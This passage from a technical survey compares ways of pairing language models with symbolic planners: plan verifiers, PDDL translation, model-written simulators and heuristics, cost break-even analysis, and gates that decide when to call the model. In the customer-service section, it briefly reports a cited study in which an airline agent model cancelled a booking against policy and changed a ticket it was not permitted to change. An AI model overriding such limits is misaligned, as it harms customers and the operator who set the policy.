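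| Mystery Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3% | 65.5% |

The loop adds little when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained most on the version that was hard for it. The Blocksworld gain for GPT-4o probably overstates the checker's contribution. In a separate ablation by Zhang and colleagues, feedback added 14.5 points to the model's initial 53.3%.

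None of these is a current frontier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only one attempt at each competition task. More attempts, each checked by VAL, could only have raised its score, since VAL doesn't reject valid plans, but it is unknown by how much.

### What approval means

A sound checker can approve a bad plan, because the written rules may be wrong or leave out part of what the user wanted.

*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) traces commands through a simulated fleet of twenty robots. In one run, an operator asked for a column, and the language model wrote a plan that placed the robots side by side. The structural check covered only the plan's format, so the plan passed and the robots took up the wrong formation. In another run, the system reported that all robots had arrived while robot 0, which the operator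 had included, was still at its starting point. A replanning step had removed robot 0 from the list that the arrival check used, so the check covered fewer robots than the operator had specified.

A checker can also reject correct plans. Gundawar and colleagues found that the scoring code for calendar scheduling accepted only one answer per problem, although some problems had several correct ones. They rewrote the code before using it. With the original code, the loop would have made the model revise schedules that were already correct.

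The loop can also fail to produce an approved plan, and what happens then depends on the design. In the system in *Prefix Executability* (2026), the model can propose up to five plans. If the verifier rejects them all, the agent goes ahead without an approved plan, so the guarantee doesn't cover the tasks that are hardest for the model. In a depot where safety mattered more, the agent would stop and call a person.

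### How many tries it takes

Suppose each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. The first success then takes 1/q tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.4, the first success takes 2.5 tries on average, and 15 tries all fail in fewer than 1 in 2,000 problems.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this arithmetic in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four domains, including the Game of 24, which asks for a calculation that uses four given numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, which asks for colours on a network such that no two linked points match. In one condition, they sent the same prompt up to 15 times, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. In another, the prompt named the first error in the last answer. In a third, GPT-4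 judged its own answers.

| Domain | One try | 15 independent tries, in theory | 15 plain retries | 15 rounds, first error named | GPT-4 as its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 38% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | 87% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 8% | 0% |

Plain retries fell far short of the theory everywhere, and ten more retries raised Blocksworld only from 68% to 72%. The likely reason is that q differs from problem to problem. If half the problems have q = 0.79 and half have q = 0.01, the first try still succeeds 40% of the time, but 15 tries solve only 57% of the problems, and the average number of tries needed is about 51 instead of 2.5. The easy problems are solved quickly, and the remaining tries go to problems the model rarely solves.

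Feedback can help here because it changes the prompt. In Blocksworld, telling the model its first error beat plain retries by 19 points. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld it made no real difference, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a sound verifier. Plain retries also use far fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

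Besides reporting errors, a program can remove bad options from the prompt. Gundawar and colleagues edited their travel prompt this way, using a program to delete any lodging that the critics had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%.

The last column of the table shows why the judge has to be reliable. When GPT-4 acted as judge, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so the loop discarded right answers and went on to wrong ones. Newer models may judge better, but a model's approval still doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

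### Repairing single steps

The loop can also work on one step at a time. A step goes wrong with probability 1 − p. If the checker leads to the repair of a share r of the wrong steps, a share 1 − r survives, and the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.8, the per-step success rate is 0.998. The chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired error rises from 37% to about 82%, and the task length at which that chance falls to 50% goes from 69 steps to about 346. Repairing four in five errors has the same effect as using a model that makes a fifth as many.

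The value of r is the share of errors that the checker detects multiplied by the share of those that the model then fixes. A precondition checker detects only impossible steps, so it won't catch the model loading the wrong package if that package is in the right city. If half of all errors are of this kind, r can't exceed 0.5, and the 82% becomes 61% at best. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that has misread the delivery address will probably repeat the mistake when it tries again and carry it into later steps.

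Checkers can also raise p if developers use them in training. Shi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on household tasks, scoring its plans with a checker that ran in milliseconds. The trained model achieved a strict pass on 97.3% of held-out episodes, a relative gain of 25.9% over the starting model. They also used those episodes to monitor training, so the score may be somewhat inflated.

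### SAGE: a check before every action

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) built SAGE (Symbolic Action-Gating and Editing), a planner for household robots that checks each action before the robot carries it out. One of their examples is a plan to pick up a potato before opening the fridge it is in.

The checker is about 250 lines of hand-written Python and never calls a language model. It keeps a small symbolic state that records where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. The rules list what each action requires and what it changes. Picking something up requires that the robot has found an object and has an empty hand. Putting something into a container requires that the container is open.

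The language model first splits the task into two to five subgoals, then writes the steps for each. The checker runs through the steps, stops at the first violation and returns a reason, and the model rewrites the steps for that subgoal. If an action fails while the robot is working, the model rewrites only the remaining steps of that subgoal.

Bui and colleagues tested SAGE in the simulator AI2-THOR with five open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They also attached the checker to other planners, where it blocked 206 actions across four models and 38 tasks. For a planner that asks the model for a whole plan at once, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. This is a fair test because the simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the checker's rules. For planners that already broke the task into parts or reasoned first, the gains were 1.6 to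 8.1 points, small enough to be due to chance.

Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds. When the researchers caused one failure per task, SAGE and the systems that replanned everything recovered every time, but SAGE needed only 1.18 model calls on average, against 2.87 to 3.71 for the others. However, SAGE's planning uses about seven times as many tokens as a single request for a plan.

On VirtualHome, a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the checker changed how often plans could be executed but not how often they achieved the goal. Plans from the two smaller models were executable about 3.6 points more often, and plans from a 14-billion-parameter model 1.5 points less often. Two people rated 72 results without knowing which system had produced them. By their ratings, SAGE completed 53% of its tasks and the single-request planner completed 40%. That comparison covers the whole system,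 including its subgoals and its store of worked examples, so the difference can't all be credited to the checker.

### Who writes the checker?

The usual objection is that somebody has to write the checker's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that a simulator can stand in for a verifier, but point out that "someone has to write that simulator too".

Supporters of this view reply that checking a plan is easier than finding one, which is true of the computation. A verifier steps through the plan once, so its work grows in proportion to the plan's length. Finding a plan in classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder than the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the rules. If a PDDL file is complete enough for VAL to certify a plan, a symbolic planner can search the same file and may not need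 the language model at all. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such a planner can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run on problems it can solve.

The second view is therefore strongest where people can write rules that reject bad plans but can't write a model complete enough to produce good ones, as in customer service. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff examined 50 simulated airline conversations in which Qwen3 acted as the agent and failed seven. In one, it cancelled a booking more than 24 hours old, against the airline's policy, because it had compared the dates and ignored the times. In another, it changed a basic-economy ticket that the policy didn't allow it to change. Nobody could write a PDDL model of how an upset passenger will behave, but a line or two of code in the cancellation tool would have caught the first error. A check on bookings would miss two other failures, in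 which Qwen3 needlessly transferred the passenger to a human agent.

Language models can also write some of the rules. Gundawar and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics for the scheduling tasks and that, after small fixes, these matched the existing ones. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of SAGE's 16 rules from records of which actions succeeded and which failed. Such rules need testing before anyone relies on them.

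Sometimes the checker already exists, as it did for the Perseverance rover. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose the waypoints where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending them.

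Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language, built the route from ten-metre segments and revised its own waypoints. The mission uses the simulation every day, so the checking needed no extra setup. The rover's human drivers made the last corrections. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed them the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and they divided that stretch of the route more finely.

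Checking a plan in advance is most useful when mistakes are hard to undo. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a bad drive halfway. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never left it. The engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend planning routes, but that estimate is based on only two drives.

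## Third view: the model writes a program and the program plans

In the second view, the model has to produce a new plan for every delivery, even if a depot makes nearly the same delivery each day. Supporters of the third view would rather have the model write one piece of a planner, which a search program can then use for every delivery without calling the model.

In *Thought of Search*, the model wrote a successor function and a goal test, which a search program used to find plans. A model can also write a task description, a simulator of the world, or a heuristic for where to search first. What the model writes affects how often it has to write something new and how much harm a mistake can do.

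### Translating a request into PDDL

Language models were good translators before they were good planners. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, therefore had GPT-4 translate requests and left the planning to the symbolic planner Fast Downward. A person first writes the PDDL domain file and one worked example, which pairs a small problem in English with its task file. Each request then goes through four steps:

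1. The user describes the task in English.
2. GPT-4 reads the request and the example, and writes the task file.
3. Fast Downward searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
4. GPT-4 turns the plan back into English.

Liu and colleagues tried 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in a valid plan of any length.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans alone | GPT-4 translates and the planner plans |
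|---|---|---|
| Barman (mix cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carry objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (move crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (build towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (change flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in the task file. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out the facts that connect one tile to the next, so no plan existed. Without the worked example, the system solved nothing in any domain. In one block-stacking problem, GPT-4 made up an `(empty)` fact and omitted that one of the blocks was on the table.

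Mistakes like these are easy to notice, because the planner reports that it can't find a plan. A wrong goal is more dangerous. If the model misreads the request and writes `(at package1 paris)` as the goal, the starting state already meets it, and the planner correctly returns an empty plan. A verifier that reads the same file will approve that plan.

The planner can also find better plans than the model would. Liu and colleagues asked a home robot to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can that stood on the way. In GPT-4's plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry first and then came back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. Fast Downward found a route with a travel cost of 22.

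The gap in the table reflects the models of 2023, and the best models can now write valid plans for hard competition tasks unaided. Translation still replaces long model reasoning with a few seconds of planning on one processor core. But the model has to write a new task file for each request, so the hundredth delivery takes as many model calls as the first. A person also has to write the domain file, unless a model can be trusted to write it correctly.

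### Writing a simulator from experience

An agent can also learn the rules by acting. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had GPT-4 write a Python simulator of a game or a household, and a search program then planned inside that simulator. Their agent works in a loop:

1. The agent takes at least ten actions. For each one it records the state before, the action, the reward and the state after.
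2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes two functions. One predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the other predicts the reward for a given goal.
3. A program runs both functions on every record. It sends wrong predictions back to GPT-4, which corrects the code.
4. A planner searches in the simulator and chooses the next action. If the result contradicts the simulator, the agent goes back to step 2.

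Suppose the first version of the simulator puts the package in the truck whenever the agent tries to load it. The agent then tries to load the truck in London while the package is in Paris, and nothing happens. The code predicted that the package would be loaded, so GPT-4 adds a check that the truck and the package are in the same city. The agent has learned the same precondition that a person wrote by hand in the PDDL file.

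Many simulators can fit the same few records. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, called optimism, that the planner must be able to find a sequence of actions that ends in a reward in the simulated world. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key that the agent has never found. The requirement leads GPT-4 to write a reward function that the agent might be able to satisfy, such as one that rewards touching the key. The guess may be wrong, but it sends the agent looking for the key. In the household simulator ALFWorld, the agent earned no reward without this requirement. In Sokoban, where rewards come often, the requirement made little difference.

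They also proved a limit on how long the learning can take. If the planner is optimal and some program the agent could write is correct, the agent reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the largest number of steps that any state can be from any other. K is the size of the largest set of records in which none follows from the rest, so it limits how many times the world can surprise the agent. In the example with one truck and one package, D is 5, because an agent with the truck in London and the package in Paris needs five actions to swap them. If three surprises were enough to settle the rules, the agent would need at most 20 actions.

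In Sokoban, the agent built its simulator from the first 50 actions, and the code also worked on levels with more boxes. Writing it took about 400,000 tokens, or $15, and the agent could then act indefinitely without calling the model again. A ReAct agent solved only 15% of the basic levels. Sokoban was certainly in GPT-4's training data, so Tang and colleagues added teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned those as well. In ALFWorld, the simulator grew to more than 250 lines. The agent usually needed about 20 exploratory steps to get its first reward, and it later corrected details of the simulator, such as the rule that it can't take things out of a closed container.

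Tang and colleagues assumed that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the state comes as a list of objects with exact properties. A loading crew that misses one package in fifty violates the first assumption, and a camera image violates the second. The agent also failed on Sokoban levels with five or more boxes because its planner was too weak, although its simulator was adequate.

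*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, from the same year, also had models repair their simulators after wrong predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats code as a standard kind of world model because people can inspect it, replay it and test it separately from the model that wrote it. Recent agents have written simulators for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

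### Writing a search heuristic

Even with a correct simulator, the search can take too long. Planners usually speed it up with a heuristic, a function h(s) that estimates how many actions separate state s from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

For the package in Paris, a simple heuristic counts the loading, driving and unloading still to do. The estimate starts at 3. It rises to 4 if the truck leaves empty, because the truck has to come back, and falls to 2 if the truck loads the package. The search therefore loads the package first, then drives and unloads, and never explores the empty trip further.

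Good heuristics for a particular domain take an expert a lot of work. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write them in Python:

1. The prompt contains the domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, two heuristics for other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes.
2. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, which gives 25 candidate heuristics.
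3. A program tries each candidate on the training tasks, with five minutes per task.
4. The planner keeps the candidate that solves the most tasks and uses it for every new task in the domain.

A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the search still takes its actions and preconditions from the PDDL file. It can also make the search incomplete. If the heuristic returns infinity for a state that leads to the goal, the search may discard that state, so the checklist requires a finite value for every state from which the goal can be reached.

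Corrêa and colleagues tested the method on 90 tasks in each of eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488. The table compares four heuristics, all used with greedy best-first search. FF is a standard general-purpose heuristic, and the additive heuristic was the strongest of the six general-purpose heuristics they tried in Fast Downward. The last two columns show heuristics made for one domain at a time, by statistical learning and by DeepSeek-R1.

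| Domain | FF, in Python | Additive, in C++ | Learned, in C++ | DeepSeek-R1, in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| All 720 tasks | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

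DeepSeek-R1's heuristics matched the best learned ones, although they ran in a slow teaching planner written in Python. Their lead over the additive heuristic comes from Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport, and they did worse in Floortile, Sokoban and Childsnack. The code is simple. The Blocksworld heuristic adds one for each block in the wrong place and two for every block on top of it.

The method is also cheap. DeepSeek-R1's 25 heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, and the whole study cost about $7. About 8.5% of those heuristics crashed on every training task, but the selection step discards them, so each failure wastes only about three cents. Heuristics from a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 crashed 64.5% of the time and solved fewer tasks than FF.

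In their later study of frontier models, Corrêa and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write whole plans for new tasks of similar sizes from the same eight domains. It solved 44% of them, while search with its heuristics solved 52%. The heuristics had their largest lead in Miconic, where plans run to hundreds of steps and search solved 100% of the tasks, compared with 60% when the model wrote whole plans. But in Childsnack, the model solved 73% by writing whole plans, and search solved only 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved 68% with whole plans, so a fair comparison today would need heuristics from an equally recent model.

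The cost per task falls further if one heuristic works in every domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had three language models rewrite C++ heuristics over 320 rounds, keeping the best of each kind as starting points for the next round. Each run cost between $16 and $33. On eight domains not used for training, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than any of the hand-made ones. Runs that began with a heuristic that gives almost no guidance did better than runs that began with the FF heuristic, probably because they explored more varied ideas. All the heuristics were compared within one simple search method, so the results don't show that the new ones beat complete planners, which combine several heuristics with cleverer searches.

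Language models can even help find shortest plans, a task where symbolic planners are still far ahead of models that write plans directly. Search algorithms such as A* guarantee a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), the model's code only chooses which simplified versions of a task to solve, and the exact solutions of those versions can't overestimate that distance. A poor choice slows the search, but the search still finds a shortest plan. The resulting heuristics matched or beat the best systematic method in five of seven domains.

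By contrast, the method in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) has the model write new heuristics for each task, so its model use grows with the number of tasks.

### Asking the model only about unknown transitions

At a real depot, some rules are known, some appear in the logs and some nobody has met yet. Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, built a world model with a layer for each case. When the search needs to know what action a does in state s, it tries the layers in this order:

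1. The rules. If someone has written down the action's preconditions and effects, the program applies them, with a confidence of 1.
2. The counts. If the logs show what the action did before, the program predicts its most frequent effect. Its confidence is the number of observations divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1.
3. The language model. The program asks the model, gives the answer a confidence of 0.5 and stores it for reuse.

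The search keeps its results in a graph instead of a tree, so two routes to the same state share one entry. At each state it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average value found so far for the action, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(s) is how often it has tried any action there, and k sets how much to explore. The second term is large for actions that the search has neglected. This protects it from an action that looks good at first but leads to a dead end. States closer to the goal have higher values, and the search subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions.

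The cost argument compares this with a search that asks the model at every node. If B is the number of options the search tries at each step, D is the number of steps and c is the price of a call, such a search costs about

B × D × c

per task. GATS pays U × c, where U is the number of distinct transitions (pairs of a state and an action) that neither the rules nor the counts can resolve.

Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps, the search tries ten options at each step, and a model call costs one cent. Asking the model every time takes 200 calls, or $2 per delivery and $200 for a hundred deliveries. Williams and Nowicki guess that about one query in ten would reach the model in an open-ended domain, so the first delivery would take 20 calls and cost 20 cents. If each of the other 99 deliveries includes five new transitions, the total is 515 calls, or $5.15. If they include none, the total stays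 at 20 cents.

The number of model calls saved depends on how often the same transitions recur. GATS stores each answer under the full state and the action. If ten packages can each be in Paris, in London or in the truck, there are 59,049 arrangements for each position of the truck, and GATS would treat a question about driving on an icy road as new in every one. The outcome counts ignore the state, so after ten observed drives the program no longer needs to call the model. But this can cause errors, because if a gate opened ten times in daylight, the program will assign full confidence to it opening at night.

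GATS solved all 100 invented tasks of about three to seven steps. LATS, which asks a language model to propose and rate actions throughout its search, solved 92%, and ReAct solved 64%. On 120 harder tasks, GATS solved 100%, LATS 88.9% and ReAct 23.9%. LATS used about 37 model calls per task in one count and about 60 in another, while the formula predicts about 50. GATS made about 50 calls once, to set up its world model, and none while planning.

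These results provide little evidence about unknown actions. Williams and Nowicki supplied the rules for every action, so the first layer answered every query during planning. LATS and ReAct had to guess the effects with Llama 3.2, a fairly weak model. The experiment therefore compares search over exact rules with a weak model's guesses, and the one-in-ten figure for open domains remains untested. The program looks ahead by breadth-first search, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 actions and ten steps.

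### When a program pays for itself

Let W be the cost of writing the program, n the number of steps in a task, c the price of a model call and s the price of one search. An end-to-end agent that makes one call per step pays n × c for each task. After m tasks, the agent has cost m × n × c, and the program has cost W + m × s. The two are equal when m(nc − s) = W, so the program pays off after

m = W / (nc − s)

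tasks. If a search costs more than the calls it replaces, the program never pays off. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) makes the same comparison for web automation, where an agent pays for every step of every run and a compiled workflow pays for a single call.

If each model call costs a cent and each search a tenth of a cent, the $15 Sokoban simulator pays for itself after about 15 tasks of 100 steps, or about 150 tasks of ten steps. Long tasks favour the program even more if the agent rereads its whole history, because each later call then costs more.

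Whether cheaper models make programs less attractive depends on who writes the program. If a model writes it and the model's price halves, the writing cost W and the agent's cost nc both halve, so the break-even point hardly moves. If an engineer writes it, W stays the same while nc halves, so it takes twice as many tasks to recover W.

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) describes a system that turned the procedures for 87 agent tasks into programs, which cost $67 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $116 with Claude Opus 4.8. Model calls per task fell from 23.6 to 5.6 with Sonnet and from 20.9 to 6.7 with Opus. Across all the tasks combined, the programs broke even after a single reuse. Individually, 67 of the 87 tasks broke even after one reuse with Sonnet, but only 39 did with Opus.

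In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, for example to add a calendar entry. They converted recordings of three agent runs into a program that needs one short model call to read the details of each new request. Working programs recovered their cost after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 if the cost includes the three recorded runs.

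But nine of their 20 attempts never produced a working program, and failures cost far more than successes. With DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens and the median successful one 259,000. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of getting a working program is

W = C + (1/p − 1) × F,

where C is the cost of a successful attempt and F the cost of a failed one. DeepSeek Flash succeeded on three of seven kinds of task, which puts W at about 2.5 million tokens, ten times the cost of a successful attempt. This is a rough figure, because the failures came from different and perhaps harder tasks, but it shows how much a count of successes alone can flatter the method.

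The depot also doesn't know how many similar deliveries it will get. Ming and colleagues' system estimates future demand from past demand, and writes a program only if it expects to save more tokens than the program will use, including those lost to failures. A separate limit keeps total token use within 1.25 times what the agent alone would have used, even after a run of bad guesses. In simulations based on recorded orders of task arrivals, the system used 17.3% fewer tokens than ReAct. A working program saves much more than that on each use, but many tasks don't recur often enough to justify writing one.

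### When the program is wrong

The main objection to this view is that an error in a program can ruin every later plan that relies on it. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of deliveries, and each failure is independent of the others. About 50 of every 1,000 deliveries will fail. If a simulator instead has a 5% chance of containing an error that ruins every plan, the expected number of failures is still 50, but either no deliveries fail or all 1,000 do.

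An error of that size is at least visible on the first day, but errors in rules that rarely matter are harder to find. If a rule affects one action in 200, a record of 50 random actions has a 78% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, a simulator that ignores the rule still fits the whole record.

How much damage an error does also depends on what the model wrote:

| The model writes | It is reused for | An error can cause |
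|---|---|---|
| A task file | One request | No plan, or a valid plan for the wrong task |
| A simulator | Every task in that world | Impossible plans, or no plan where one exists |
| A heuristic | Every task in the domain | Slow searches, or a discarded solution |
| An answer about one transition | Every search that meets it | A wrong step in those plans |

Supporters reply that people can test a program against recorded experience and repair it, whereas they can't correct a single error about loading trucks inside a language model. The best evidence for this reply is *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote simulators for seven text-based environments, including mazes, a shopping site and household tasks, using only logs of what earlier agents did and saw.

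The model first reads a selection of logged actions, with successes and failures of each type, so that it learns when an action doesn't work. A program then replays other logs through the simulator and sends the model up to 16 of the worst errors. The model proposes several corrected versions. The system accepts one only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on all of these other logs, so it rejects a correction that fixes the listed examples but breaks something else.

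With the full system, agents finished 72.9% of tasks on average. Without the repair loop they finished 65.0%, and without the selection of contrasting examples, 60.0%. Repair removed 79% of the replay errors when Qwen3-Coder wrote the code but only 12% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, so how much testing helps depends on how well the model can use the results.

Testing simulators by replaying logs may also favour ones that are worse for planning. Bai and colleagues measured how closely each simulator's predicted text matched the real text. A table of memorised responses raised the match from 0.57 to 0.69 (1 is perfect) but lowered the share of finished tasks from 76.4% to 72.9%. A fine-tuned language model had the closest match, at 0.85, but the share of finished tasks was only 63.5%. To help choose an action, a simulator has to predict the differences between the options correctly, and it can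 do that while getting much of the wording wrong.

The version that planned with a simulator written by Qwen3-Coder finished 76.4% of tasks, about the same as the version that asked a language model to predict the results of actions (75.7%). Those predictions used about 64,000 tokens per task. Writing a simulator took about 452,000 tokens per environment, so by the eighth task it had used fewer tokens than the predictions would have. The simulator replaced only the predictions, and the agents still used a language model to suggest actions and choose among them. Plain ReAct finished 74.4%, and the simulator version's lead over it came entirely from the maze games. On the household tasks, ReAct finished 17.5% and the simulator version 6.0%.

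Ming and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their system deployed a program only if it could repeat all three recorded tasks, which is why so many attempts ended without a deployed program. They compared six Android programs with the agent on 180 new requests. The programs succeeded 178 times and the agent 157 times. The tests caught most potential errors before any user saw them, so those errors only wasted tokens. But the tests can't catch failures caused by later changes, such as an app update that moves a button.

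A simulator can help reveal such changes during use because it predicts the result of each action. If it predicts that the package is in the truck but the crew reports an empty truck, the system detects the mismatch at once. It can then search again from the real state, have the model correct the code, or hand that one delivery to the model.

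## Fourth view: a symbolic planner leads and the model is called only when needed

Supporters of the fourth view have a symbolic planner choose the actions and a gate decide when to call the language model. For example, if the planner predicted a loaded truck but the crew reports an empty one, the gate decides whether that mismatch justifies a call.

Jung and Son advise designers to "exhaust declarative structure first, and reserve the LLM for gated residual revision". The residual is the work the written rules don't handle, and "revision" means the model adjusts the planner's policy but leaves individual actions to the planner. They limit this advice to tasks in which a program can represent beliefs, score actions and carry out revisions. A depot probably fits these conditions, but a conversation with an upset airline passenger doesn't.

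### Why call the model so rarely

Most turns in a long task are routine. Making 100 deliveries from Paris to London takes about 400 actions, and the planner can work out all of them. If a model call costs one cent and takes five seconds, calling the model before every action costs $4 and takes 33 minutes. Calling it on 4.3% of turns, the rate in Jung and Son's Battleship experiment, costs 17 cents and takes about a minute and a half.

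Calling a model can also make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict, during an agent's run, whether the run would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its input. Given one failing run and one successful run, the small model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But on questions that take several look-ups to answer, the accuracy of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. On a set of 30 general assistant tasks, all three agents in the study did worse with every version of the intervention. The interruptions rescued some failing runs but derailed more runs that would have succeeded. A model call could likewise derail a symbolic planner that already has a valid plan.

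A gate also makes the model's contributions easy to count and audit. Jung and Son's gate opens on conditions that the program computes from a recorded state, so an engineer can later check why the system called the model on a given turn. In an end-to-end agent, removing one job from the prompt also changes how the model does the others.

### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a signal, a threshold, a cooldown and a fallback.

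The signal is a number that should rise when the planner needs help. One simple choice is a running average of prediction errors, which Jung and Son use as part of theirs. Suppose the system updates the average e after every loading:

e ← 0.75 e + 0.25 x,

where x is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the crew misses one package, e rises from 0 to 0.25 and then fades. If the crew misses two in a row, e reaches 0.44. With a threshold of 0.4, the planner deals with the first miss alone by sending the truck back, and the second miss opens the gate.

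A system can also use the planner's failure as a signal. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes a system that splits a large problem into smaller ones, gives each to Fast Downward, and calls a language model only where the planner finds no plan. In one version, the model proposes an intermediate state and the planner finds the actions that reach it, so the actions are still legal. In *DUPLEX* (2026), a small language model extracts facts from a request, and a script writes them into PDDL templates. If the planner then reports that the task is unsolvable, the system treats this as a sign of a faulty translation.

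If a language model or a trained policy acts by default, the signal usually comes from its own probabilities. Let q(a) be the probability it gives to action a, out of n possible actions. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, use the normalised entropy

H = −(1 / ln n) Σ q(a) ln q(a),

which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. Entropy can miss a tie. If there are 50 possible actions and the model splits its probability evenly between two of them, the choice is a coin flip, but H is only 0.18. Park and colleagues therefore add 1 to the signal whenever the two likeliest actions are nearly tied. Other gates collect several proposed actions and open when they disagree.

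The threshold sets how high the signal must be to open the gate. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) sets it by budget, recording the signal over 100 practice episodes and picking the value that would have opened the gate about five times per episode. A threshold can also come with a guarantee, though a weak one. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) considers a signal u that estimates the probability that the present moment is critical, with an error of at most ε. If the gate opens whenever u exceeds θ, the probability that a moment is critical and the gate stays shut is at most θ + ε. With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is 15%, so if one moment in five is critical, the gate could still miss three-quarters of the critical ones.

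A cooldown keeps the gate shut for a few turns after each call. Without one, a signal that stays high would trigger a call every turn, before the last answer could take effect. Jung and Son's gate waits three turns. Wang proves that calls can be spaced out even without a cooldown. If the signal drops to s₀ after a call and rises by at most L per turn, at least (θ − s₀) / L turns pass before the next call. With θ = 0.7, s₀ = 0.1 and L = 0.2, that is three turns. But a poor answer may not bring the signal down, so a depot would be safer with a fixed cooldown.

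The fallback is what the system does when the model's answer is unusable. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) presents ASK, a system in which a trained policy consults a language model and keeps its own action if the model's answer doesn't fit the required format. Park and colleagues' system falls back on the agent's most likely action, and Jung and Son's falls back on a ready-made revision that needs no model.

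An answer in the right format can still be bad advice. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) therefore separates the decision to ask the model from the decision to follow its answer. The system keeps a low and a high estimate of each action's value, and it follows the advice only if the advised action's low estimate is within a fixed tolerance of the highest high estimate for any action. A symbolic planner gets part of this protection by checking each action's preconditions. If the model suggests unloading a package that isn't in the truck, the planner rejects the suggestion and keeps its own plan.

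### The value of a call

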